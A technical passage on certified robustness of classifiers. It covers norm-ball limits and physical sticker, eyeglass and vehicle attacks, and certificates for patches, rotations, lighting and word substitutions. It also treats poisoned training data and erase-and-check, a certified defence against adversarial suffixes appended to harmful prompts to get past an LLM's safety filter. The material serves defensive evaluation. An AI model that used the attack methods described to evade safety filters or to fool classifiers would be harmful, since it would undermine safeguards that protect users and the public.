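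*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* therefore argues that researchers should publish a Pareto front for each method, meaning all the trained versions that no other version beats on one accuracy without doing worse on the other. It searched for these versions with 300 training trials per method and benchmark. The results showed that researchers had tuned some older methods poorly, so some of the field's apparent progress came from better tuning. For example, CROWN-IBP, which uses CROWN bounds during training, gained nearly six points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 over the best published results.

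The time limit mattered less. On CIFAR-10, the fronts stayed the same when the limit for each image fell from 1,000 seconds to 100, and total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. All of these networks had certified training, so the result doesn't show how much extra time would help verify a network like De Palma's teacher.

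### The first 500 images

The ImageNet64 student has a certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 images and 13.96% on all 50,000. Both figures come from the same network, so differences between training runs cannot explain the gap.

Sampling error cannot explain it either. If the 500 images were a random sample, the verifier should have certified about 70 of them, with a standard deviation of about 8. It certified 28, and the chance of a count that low is less than one in 50 million. The TinyImageNet subset is too easy rather than too hard, with 163 images certified where a random sample would give about 139. A gap that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in fifty. The subset's certified accuracy, 32.6%, is even higher than the attacked accuracy on the full test set, 32.30%, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same images. On CIFAR-10 the subset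 and the full set agree closely.

The order of the images could explain this pattern. CIFAR-10's test images come in mixed order, but programs often load the other two collections one class folder at a time. Both collections have 50 test images per class, so the first 500 images would then cover only 10 of the 200 or 1,000 classes. Some classes are much easier than others, so accuracy on those 10 could differ noticeably from accuracy on the full test set. If certified accuracy on ImageNet64 varied between classes with a standard deviation of 12 points, the average over 10 classes would have a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, and a shortfall of 8 points would be unusual but not astonishing. This explanation is a guess, because De Palma doesn't state the order. The code is public, so anyone could check by printing the labels of the first 500 images.

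The comparison between teacher and student is still valid because both were tested on the same images. But the 5.6% is a poor estimate of the student's performance on ImageNet64 as a whole.

Choosing a subset of classes can also change the task. To save computing time, Hu and colleagues ran their scaling experiments on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. At radius 1, their network with one billion parameters reached a certified accuracy of 30.0% on those classes and 21.1% on all 1,000. The smaller task is easier because each image has fewer wrong labels to be confused with. Both figures are correct, but quoting 30.0% as the result "on ImageNet" would be misleading.

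### A checklist for a score

A supplier who quotes a certified accuracy should be able to fill in the right-hand column of this table for its own product. The answers shown are for De Palma's ImageNet64 networks.

| Ask for | Example |
|---|---|
| The radius | 1/255, or one step of an 8-bit image file |
| The norm | ℓ∞, so every colour value may change at once |
| The test images, and whether they are a subset | All 50,000 images in the standard validation set, which also served for tuning |
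| The time limit | 600 seconds per image |
| The clean accuracy given up | 28.62% remains, compared with 40.30% for the adversarially trained teacher |
| The share left uncertified | 85.88%: 71.38% mislabelled without an attack, 10.27% changed by AutoAttack, 4.23% undecided |

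## Comparing the certified perturbations with the stated threat

De Palma's ImageNet64 certificates cover changes of up to one step in each colour value of an 8-bit image. A supplier who offers these certificates as protection against altered road signs has to show that the alterations stay within this limit. One way is to photograph a sign from the same spot with and without the alteration, subtract one picture from the other, and compare the size of the difference with the certified radius.

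### How large the certified changes are

The table makes this comparison for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. The last two columns show whether a change fits in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 or an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 (0.14), two sets that researchers often certify.

| Change | Largest change to one value | ℓ2 length | Within ℓ∞ 8/255? | Within ℓ2 36/255? |
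|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value moves by 36 levels | 36 levels | 0.14 | No | Yes, just |
| The whole picture gets 1 level brighter | 1 level | 0.22 | Yes | No |
| The whole picture gets 8 levels brighter | 8 levels | 1.74 | Yes, just | No |
| The whole picture gets 9 levels brighter | 9 levels | 1.96 | No | No |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 255 levels | 1.73 | No | No |
| A 5 by 5 patch turns from black to white | 255 levels | 8.66 | No | No |
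| A black-and-white edge from top to bottom moves by one pixel | 255 levels | 9.80 | No | No |

The patch contains 75 colour values, so its ℓ2 length is √75, about 61 times the ℓ2 radius. Moving the edge by one pixel gives an even larger ℓ2 length, though a viewer would hardly notice the change. Brightening the whole picture by one level is invisible, yet it exceeds the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ∞ ball allows brightening by up to 8 levels, but a cloud passing over the road can easily change a picture by more than that.

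Photographs of 224 by 224 pixels can have larger certified radii, but they also have far more colour values. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, randomized smoothing can certify an ℓ2 radius of at most 1.91. A perturbation of that size could change every colour value in such a photograph by 1.3 levels, or turn one pixel from black to white, but not two.

The stated threat may also use a different norm from the certificate. *Position* gives a theorem for converting between them. For an input with d values, a certificate with an ℓp radius of r also guarantees a radius of r in any ℓq norm with q smaller than p. If q is larger than p, it guarantees only r × d^(1/q − 1/p), where 1/∞ counts as 0. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 ÷ √3072, or about 2.3/255, so it doesn't rule out an attack that changes every value by 3/255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an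 ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, because an attacker could put the whole change into a single value.

*Position* also claims that an attacker who can switch norms can negate any ℓp certificate. Its theorem supports a weaker claim, because a smaller guarantee always remains after the switch. But the paper is right that a mismatch between the certificate and the threat can create unfounded confidence. It adds that ℓp certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, which is consistent with the last row of the table.

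### Stickers and eyeglass frames

Mangal and colleagues cite physical attacks, including stickers on stop signs and patterned eyeglass frames, as evidence of a security problem. Both changes are far larger than the certified radii.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues wanted a pattern that would keep causing misclassification as a car approached a sign. They collected pictures of stop signs at different distances and angles, added artificial crops and brightness changes, and searched for one pattern that made the network classify the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all of them. A mask confined the pattern to areas shaped like graffiti, and a penalty in the search favoured colours that a printer can reproduce.

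Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the network misclassified it as they intended from all 15 camera positions in the stationary test. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a smartphone mounted on the car, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. A similar attack on a second network, with "Speed Limit 80" as the target, succeeded from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

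Mangal and colleagues describe the sticker experiment as an attack on autonomous vehicles, but it did not include an autonomous vehicle. Eykholt and colleagues built both networks, knew all the weights and cropped each picture by hand. When a program cropped the pictures semi-randomly, the stickers produced the intended label in 70% of cases on one network and 60% on the other. They produced a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, and an unintended wrong label could be just as dangerous.

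The changes made by the stickers fall outside the usual norm balls. Suppose a pixel of red paint has the colour values 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a white sticker turns all three into 1. This changes the pixel by 1.29 in ℓ2 norm, about nine times the radius 36/255. Even a radius of 1.91 covers only two such pixels. Certificates designed for patches can cover changes of this shape, but norm-ball certificates at these radii cannot.

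The eyeglass frames come from Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They printed patterned frames on glossy paper for about 22 cents a pair, and three of them wore the frames to test the attack on two face-recognition networks whose weights they knew. When the wearer only wanted to avoid recognition, the attack worked in 80% to 100% of the pictures. One of the three needed larger frames for this because the normal size never worked for him against one of the networks.

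Impersonating a particular person was harder and succeeded in 16% to 100% of the pictures. Requiring a minimum confidence before the system accepts a face stopped two of six impersonations completely, but two others still worked every time.

The normal frames cover about 6.5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, or nearly 9,800 colour values. The pattern could change each of those values by only about five levels and stay within an ℓ2 radius of 1.91. Sharif and colleagues found that just printing a pattern and scanning it back introduces an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel.

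That error is also why they did not use invisible changes. The ones they tried, which were spread over the whole face and averaged 1.7 levels per pixel, always worked when applied directly to the image file. But the printing error is more than ten times larger and would probably have obscured them. An attacker with a printer therefore cannot make most of the small changes that a norm ball covers. Those changes better match an attacker who can edit the file itself, for example before uploading it to a website.

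### Tests on real vehicles

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's sign reader. More recent tests show that such attacks can work on real cars but usually don't.

For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published sticker attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, to try to prevent the cars from detecting stop signs and speed limit signs. They had no access to the cars' networks, so they computed the stickers on two kinds of publicly available model and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars. They drove past the sign three times at 5 mph for each combination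 of car, sign, attack and public model.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two worked on all three drives, and both hid the stop sign from the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks that carried over from one model to another.

Wang and colleagues think that memory is a major reason for the difference. They showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four models remembered the sign until they had passed its position. Stickers can hide a sign from such a car only if they work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the stickers have an independent 90% chance of working at each, the sign stays hidden only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Memory makes fake signs more likely to succeed,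 because they need to deceive the car only once. A fake sign with an independent 10% chance of working at each of ten moments would succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car model without memory also resisted all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on it, and both successful attacks were on a model with memory. The cars' networks may have differed too much from the public ones for the attacks to work. An attacker who could copy a car's own network might do better, although Wang and colleagues calculate that memory would reduce the success rate of some such attacks from 50% or more to at most 6.6%.

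Attacks can also target distance estimation rather than sign recognition. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance by matching points between two pictures. A repeating pattern confuses the matching. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the pattern as black-and-white stripes. Against one commercial camera, the attack could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving program.

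A classifier certificate would not help here, because the attack changes a distance, not a label. Two of the matching algorithms that Bhupathiraju and colleagues attacked are not even neural networks.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which a car drives ahead of a self-driving vehicle and displays changing patterns to steer it. In simulation, the attack diverted the vehicle to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 pairs of routes. The attack has to keep working for much longer than a sticker on a single sign does. The simulated result does not show how often it would work on a real road.

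A hacker covered a Toyota with a printed pattern, and cameras already in public use did not recognize it as a car, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026). The cameras came from Flock, a company that sells licence-plate readers to police. The Polish site Benchmark.pl, in *Nakleił na Toyotę Yaris "pelerynę niewidkę". AI nie wiedziała, co widzi* (2026), attributes the claim to the pattern's creator, so this case is weaker evidence than a controlled test. Like the other attacks on vehicles described here, it was a demonstration and not an attempt to hurt anyone.

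### What attackers are free to do

People can easily see the stickers, the stripes and the wrapped Toyota. This fits an argument that Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had made years earlier. They asked what real attackers have to avoid, and sorted the answers by how much freedom the attacker has:

| The attacker's input must | Example |
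|---|---|
| look identical to a given original | No convincing example found |
| keep the content of a given original | A pirated stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| look unsuspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| contain something the attacker wants to deliver | Spam or malware |
| meet no condition | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

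Norm-ball certificates come closest to the case in the top row. But pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers make their images from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

Gilmer and colleagues then examined the threats that papers on defences usually mention. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Someone who wants to get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard would do better with a good mask than with patterned glasses, because the mask can deceive the guard too. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets would do better with a spray that overexposes the licence plate than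 with a plate that only a computer misreads, because a person may review the photograph.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong. De Palma's CIFAR-10 network for ε = 8/255 mislabels about 45% of unaltered images, so this attack would take about two tries on average. Certified training increases such errors, so Gilmer and colleagues argue that it should be presumed to make a system less secure unless the system's designers can show otherwise.

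Goodfellow, one of the authors, disagrees with part of this. He thinks the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other networks. Small perturbations are dangerous by that standard, because a simple calculation produces them reliably. He would weight accuracy under attack and accuracy without an attacker by how often designers expect attacks.

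The argument about easier attacks is strong for stop signs, but attackers can still benefit from subtlety. Someone soon repairs a fallen sign, while a sticker that looks like graffiti might stay up for months. Sharif and colleagues chose glasses because a person wearing them can plausibly deny having done anything. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny, but they treat this as an advantage for the attacker, not a limit on what the attacker can do. If a certificate rules out invisible changes, the attacker can try slightly more visible ones, and even a discreet attacker has no reason to stop at 8 levels out of 255.

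### When the correct label changes inside the ball

A larger radius would cover more of these attacks, but it can also include pictures that should get a different label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, shows this for handwritten digits. At ε = 0.4, an attacker can darken a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, which almost erases the stroke. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so a classifier must give the same label to every picture certified at that radius.

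Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that takes a digit, finds a similar-looking digit of another class, and moves the picture towards it within the permitted distance. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand. They then asked 40 people to label samples of both, mixed with normal digits. At ε = 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of the handmade ones.

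The network tested on these pictures had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the pictures made by the program, it kept the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the people's only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures, its label matched theirs 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

These errors follow from a correct proof. If a picture of a 3 is certified at ε = 0.4, the network must answer 3 for every image in the ball, including those that now show a 5. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack only if the true label stays the same throughout the ball, as the theorem by Mangal and colleagues assumes. That assumption fails for this network, so its certified accuracy of 87% is not a lower bound on its accuracy under attack.

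The certified radii for photographs are much smaller, and Tramèr and colleagues tested only digits because no network for photographs was robust at large enough radii. They cite one study in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and another in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. De Palma's largest radius for photographs is 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues also replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of length 19, about ten times the 1.91 that smoothing can certify with σ = 0.5.

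For small objects, a much smaller radius is enough to cause problems. Suppose a distant stop sign occupies 5 by 5 pixels, and each of its 75 colour values differs from the background by 0.2. Erasing the sign takes a change of 0.2 × √75, or 1.73. If the network labels this photograph "stop sign" with a certified radius of 1.91, it must also give that label to the same scene without the sign. That mistake might be harmless, but a change of the same size would also erase a distant pedestrian with the same dimensions and contrast.

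Choosing a smaller radius avoids certificates for wrong answers of this kind, but it may not remove the side effects of training. Tramèr and colleagues found that even digit networks trained to resist only changes below 0.1 were more likely than ordinary networks to miss a real change of digit. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. These networks were trained adversarially, so the result does not show how large the effect is for certified training.

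A measure of distance would solve the problem if it always put pictures with the same true label closer together than pictures with different labels. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new picture the label of the nearest example.

### The case for norm balls

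Mangal and colleagues agree that nobody can define similarity in general, and they treat this as a reason to use norm balls. A proof needs a precise set of inputs, and a norm ball, though crude, is a set whose contents everyone can agree on. If a second network were used to classify which pictures are similar, an attacker could attack both networks at once, and the proof would depend on a network that nobody had verified.

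Critics consider the norm-ball threat model too weak because real attackers can make larger changes, and too strong because it lets the attacker control every pixel. Its defenders acknowledge these criticisms but reply that norm-ball robustness is only a minimum requirement, because a network that invisible noise can mislead must be relying on something meaningless in the picture.

Robustness in the norm ball is necessary for safety when the real attacker could make every change in the ball. For example, an attacker who can upload any image that still shows the same person can add faint noise to it, so a network that fails against the noise also fails against this attacker. An attacker with stickers can change a few areas completely but cannot alter the rest of the picture, so a network could resist every sticker and still fail in the norm ball. For that threat, robustness in the ball is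 a sensible test of quality but isn't strictly necessary for safety.

Mangal and colleagues also call ℓp robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness. Although the rotated versions of a picture do not form a norm ball, the angle is a single number, so a verifier can bound it with methods first developed for pixel values. Being able to reuse these methods is a good reason to fund research on norm balls, but a network certified for small pixel changes still needs a new proof for rotations.

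Their remaining argument is that robustness in norm balls tends to bring other benefits. They cite studies in which it went together with better performance on unfamiliar kinds of input, better transfer to new tasks and more understandable predictions. They report no measurements of their own on this point, and the results elsewhere are less encouraging:

- Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit network that had withstood many attempts to break it at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. When they changed only the background and left the digit clearly readable, its accuracy under attack was 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle was also effective, and it took a median of six tries to cause an error.
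- Tramèr and colleagues point out that training at 0.3 gives very little robustness at 0.4, even in the same norm. They also cite studies in which training for one kind of small change made networks less robust to others.

These tests used deliberate attacks, which are harder to withstand than ordinary bad weather, so a network could fail all of them and still have become better at reading signs in fog. The certificate doesn't show whether it has, because even light fog usually changes a picture by more than the ball allows. For example, mixing 10% white into a mid-grey picture raises every value by 0.05, or about 13 levels. A supplier who expects certified training to help with fog or blur would have to test the certified network and an ordinary one on the same foggy or blurred pictures. The comparison should count all errors, because the certified network may already make many more in clear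 weather.

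## Certificates for patches, rotations, word changes and prompts

Researchers can also replace the norm ball with a set of inputs changed in ways that resemble the effects of an attack or the weather. The proof then covers much larger changes, but only of the chosen kind, and each kind needs its own method.

### Patches

In the standard patch threat model, an attacker can pick one square anywhere in the picture and set its pixels to any values. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) defend against this attacker by covering parts of the picture with blank squares called masks. The method works with any image classifier.

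The designer first decides how large a patch to allow. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of 32 by 32 covers 2% of the picture. PatchCleanser then uses 36 overlapping masks of 64 by 64 pixels, at most 33 pixels apart, so at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it is. The program labels a picture in up to three steps:

1. It runs the classifier on 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
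2. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds a second mask, trying all 36 positions. If the label never changes, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

To certify a test image, engineers run the classifier on the clean image with every pair of masks. There are 666 combinations, including those that use the same mask twice. If the classifier is right every time, the program returns the right label whatever the patch contains and wherever it is. The proof checks each step:

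- All 36 copies cannot agree on a wrong label, because one mask hides the patch and the classifier labels that copy correctly.
- A wrong minority label cannot pass the second step, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the right label.
- If the majority is wrong, the copy whose mask hides the patch is in the minority. Its label stays right under every second mask, so the program returns it before reaching the third step.

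On ImageNet, PatchCleanser has a certified accuracy of 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of the image. Its clean accuracy is 83.9%, less than a percentage point below the undefended classifier's. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) improved the training by using the masked images that were hardest to classify. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a certified accuracy of 64.9% with this training.

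Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy for their own method, which needs only one round of masks. Exactly six masks hide each possible patch. When the labels for the masked copies disagree, the program returns a label that occurs exactly six times or, if there is none, the majority label. An attacker might exploit this with a patch that leaves the right label on a seventh copy and produces the same wrong label on all the others. No label then occurs exactly six times, so the program returns the wrong label, which has the majority. The theorems in *CertMask* concern where the masks have to go and don't exclude this case, so the 75.5% needs a further proof before it can count as certified accuracy.

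Some other high figures are for detection, which is a weaker guarantee because a detector may raise an alarm instead of giving the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), for example, reports 73.6% for a 2% patch on ImageNet. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can force a detector to raise alarms constantly. That could disable a car that has no human driver to take over.

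The guarantee also depends on the shape and number of patches. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 500 random ImageNet photographs:

| The attacker may use | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square covering 1% of the picture | 68.2% |
| Any one rectangle covering up to 1% | 49.8% |
| One square covering 2% | 63.2% |
| Two squares covering 1% each | 45.8% |

Certified accuracy falls further for larger patches, to 20.5% for a single square covering a quarter of the picture. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two leading defences cannot certify any photograph against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, which together cover about 9% of the photograph.

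Traffic signs are difficult to certify because a mask can hide the part that tells one sign from another. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* applied PatchCleanser to German signs, and networks with ordinary training reached a certified accuracy of at most 4.8%. One of these networks had no certificate for any of the 651 speed-limit pictures, since 30, 50 and 80 signs look alike when a mask covers the digits. Training on pictures with two masks raised certified accuracy to 60.0%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%, on 2,000 test pictures.

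The patch in that experiment covers 2.4% of the picture. On a sign 75 cm wide that fills the frame, that is one sticker about 12 cm square. The certificate does not cover a second sticker elsewhere on the sign. It also holds only if the pixels outside the patch stay the same, but a bright sticker can make a camera shorten its exposure and darken the rest of the picture.

These figures are all for clean, labelled test images, but an image that reaches a car may already contain a sticker. Zhou and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser's check cannot certify a patched image if the original passed the check and the patch has changed the classifier's label. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, so the labels differ and the check fails.

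Their own method looks for one mask under which the label stays the same wherever three more masks are placed. The first mask can hide a patch already in the picture, and the label's stability under the other three shows that one more patch would not change it. If the received picture differs from its original by at most one patch, the certified label is therefore the one the program would give the original. The same symmetry argument works for norm balls.

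In a test on 500 attacked ImageNet photographs, this method certified the right label for 35.1% of the pictures that the classifier alone mislabelled when the patches were 16 by 16 pixels, and 24.8% when they were 32 by 32. An earlier masking method certified none at either size. The trade-off is lower certified accuracy on clean images, which for the larger patch is 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for the earlier method.

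### Rotations and camera movement

Since a rotation depends only on its angle, a certificate can cover every angle in a range without covering every combination of pixel changes.

A sideways shift shows why this helps. Suppose a row of three pixels with values 0, 1 and 0 moves left by a fraction t of a pixel. Software usually computes the new values by averaging neighbouring pixels, which gives t, 1 − t and 0. A classifier that reports a line whenever the three values add up to more than 0.5 is right for every t, because the sum is always 1. Interval bounds treat the first two values as independent and so allow a sum of 0, but a verifier that writes both in terms of t gets the exact sum of 1.

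When an image is rotated, each pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, compute the value at a few sample angles and draw a straight line below those points. The curve might dip below the line between samples, so they calculate how fast the value can change and lower the line enough to keep it below the curve. A second line bounds the curve from above. The verifier CROWN then uses these lines, with the angle as its input. To keep the lines close to the curve, the program splits the range of angles into small pieces and proves each one separately.

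The network classified 74% of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images correctly without rotation, and this method certified 65% of the 100 for rotations of up to 10 degrees either way. It took 7.6 seconds per image, compared with 40 minutes for an earlier method with the same precision. On another network, trained to make such proofs easier, it certified 63.1% of 10,000 images. On TinyImageNet, which is harder, it certified 18% of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

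These certificates cover rotation alone. If a picture is both rotated and shifted, the proof must cover every combination of angle and shift, so the numbers of pieces multiply. With 20 pieces for the angle and 100 for a shift in two directions, the verifier would need 2,000 proofs per image.

The certificate also covers pictures that software has rotated, which can differ from what a rotated camera would record. Suppose a sharp edge between black and white runs through the middle of a pixel, so that three neighbouring pixels have the values 0, 0.5 and 1. If the scene moves left by half a pixel, the edge falls between two pixels, and an ideal camera records 0, 1 and 1. Software that averages neighbouring pixels gives 0.25, 0.75 and 1 instead. The first two values are each wrong by 0.25, or about 64 levels of an 8-bit image. This error is eight times the largest ℓ∞ radius that researchers commonly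 certify for photographs.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a camera that moves in three dimensions. A homography is a formula that maps each point in one picture of a flat object to the matching point in a picture taken from another position. The certificate can then cover a range of camera movement measured in degrees and centimetres, which an engineer can compare directly with how much a camera shakes on its mount.

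The networks they tested do badly by this measure. For a network that decides whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of test images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. For traffic-sign networks, they certified none of 100 images for turns of up to 5 degrees or movements of up to a metre. These results do not show that the uncertified images are vulnerable. In the traffic-sign tests, 178 proof attempts ran out of time, and the pixel bounds also include images that no camera movement could produce.

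Turning a camera also brings new scenery into view at the edges, and the program has to invent pixels for it. On CIFAR-10, for turns of up to 2.5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of the images when they filled the gap with black and 42% when they mirrored the picture at its edge. Neither fill reproduces what the camera would have seen there. The method also assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing in front of the object hides part of it as the camera moves, so the certificate does not cover a sign behind a lamp post.

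### Lighting and generated changes

A uniform change in lighting is easy to certify because it multiplies every pixel by the same number. The four-pixel classifier from the beginning has a score difference of −x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄, which is 1.5 for the image (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). If dimming the light multiplies every pixel by a, the difference becomes 1.5a. This is positive for every a above 0, so the label remains A however dim the light gets. The new certificate covers changes outside the certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, such as halving the light, which changes the second pixel by 0.4.

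A shadow dims some pixels more than others. If it removes three-quarters of the light from only the second and third pixels, the image becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.125, 0.4), the difference becomes −0.075, and the label changes to B. The proof for even lighting is still correct, but it doesn't cover uneven shadows, such as a tree's shadow on a road sign.

Fog, snow and age have no simple formula, so researchers can use a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. Placing this generator G in front of the classifier F makes one larger network, which a verifier can treat like any other. The certificate proves that F(G(z)) is the same class for every z in a stated region. This applies to real fog only if G produces every foggy picture the camera might take.

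A simple generator shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it makes fog by mixing the picture with white, where t is the share of white. The four-pixel classifier has a score difference of 1.5 on the original picture and 1 on an all-white image, so its difference on the foggy picture is 1.5(1 − t) + t = 1.5 − 0.5t. This is positive for every t from 0 to 1, so the certificate covers fog of any density, including t = 1, where the image is completely white and nothing of the original picture remains.

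Real fog can also be brighter in some places than in others, for example where headlights strike it. If the fog has the values (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1) instead of white, the difference is 1.5 − 2t, and the label changes once t exceeds 0.75. The certificate did not cover this case because the generator could not produce it. A supplier who uses a generator should therefore photograph real fog and measure how closely the generator can reproduce the photographs. A close match would be evidence that the generator can reproduce real fog in general, but it would not prove it.

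### Words

Mangal and colleagues note that swapping words for synonyms can change whether a network classifies a text as positive or negative. Given a list of permitted replacements for each word, a word-substitution certificate proves that no combination of them changes the label.

The proof is simple for a classifier that adds up a score for each word. Suppose a film review contains "superb" (3) and "decent" (1), all other words score 0, and the classifier labels a review positive if its total is above 0. On the list, the substitutes for "superb" are "excellent" (2.5) and "splendid" (1.5), and those for "decent" are "fair" (0.5) and "passable" (−0.5). The lowest possible total is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the classifier labels all nine versions positive.

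A text of 20 words with five choices for each has about 95 trillion versions, so a verifier cannot try them one by one. Neural networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and the verifier can find the lowest and highest value of each number over the permitted words. Interval bound propagation then carries these ranges through the network. The ranges include combinations of numbers that belong to no word.

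The certificate's usefulness depends on the list of allowed word substitutions. If "superrb" is not on the list, the proof does not cover that typing error. If the list is too broad, it includes substitutions that can change the meaning, since a reviewer who calls a plot "passable" may not think it is decent.

Such lists also don't cover added or missing words. Edit-distance certificates cover any combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a fixed number. One form of randomized smoothing provides them by making many copies of the text, deleting each word with probability p, and taking a vote among the labels the model gives the copies.

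Suppose the program deletes each word with probability p and an attacker makes r edits. With probability at least pʳ, the deletions remove every trace of the edits, and the resulting copy is just as likely to arise from the original text. The edits can therefore change the vote share by at most 1 − pʳ. If the program deletes 90% of the words and the vote is almost unanimous, six edits can't change the label, because they can change at most 47% of the votes (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47). Seven edits could change 52%, which is enough to overturn the result.

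The classifier gets only a tenth of the words. That may be enough to recognize an article about football, but if a review depends on the word "not", that word will usually be missing. Paraphrasing one sentence easily takes more than six edits, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary paraphrases.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the examples a network learns from. *Position* notes that most certificates concern changes to the input of a trained network, and lists hidden behaviours planted during training among the attacks those certificates leave out.

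Some certificates cover a limited number of poisoned training examples. In deep partition aggregation, engineers divide the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule, train one network on each part, and combine the networks' predictions by vote. Inserting or removing one example affects only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

Suppose that, of 250 networks, 150 vote for A and 80 for B. Each poisoned example can move one vote from A to B, which cuts A's lead of 70 by two. After 34 such examples, A still wins by 116 to 114. The certificate for this input therefore covers up to 34 insertions or removals, whatever the examples contain.

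In a training set of 50,000 images, 34 is less than 0.07%, while a dishonest labelling company might control 1%. Each network also learns from only 200 images, which makes it less accurate than a single network trained on the whole set. Starting all 250 networks from the same pretrained model would improve accuracy, but a poisoned example in that model's training data could then affect every vote.

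### Prompts

Attackers try to make language models comply with requests they would normally refuse by adding text to those requests. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Aounon Kumar and others proposed a certified defence called erase-and-check. It relies on a safety filter, a separate model that labels prompts as harmful or safe.

Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a harmful prompt. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the prompt as received, then with the last token erased, then the last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any version, the system refuses the request. One of these versions is the original prompt, so if the filter flags the original, the system also refuses the altered prompt, whatever the attacker added.

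The cost depends on where the attacker may add text. For a received prompt of 100 tokens:

| The attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 separate tokens anywhere | More than 10²⁰ |

More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on different versions were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real share would probably be lower because the versions are similar. A supplier should report that share alongside the certified detection rate.

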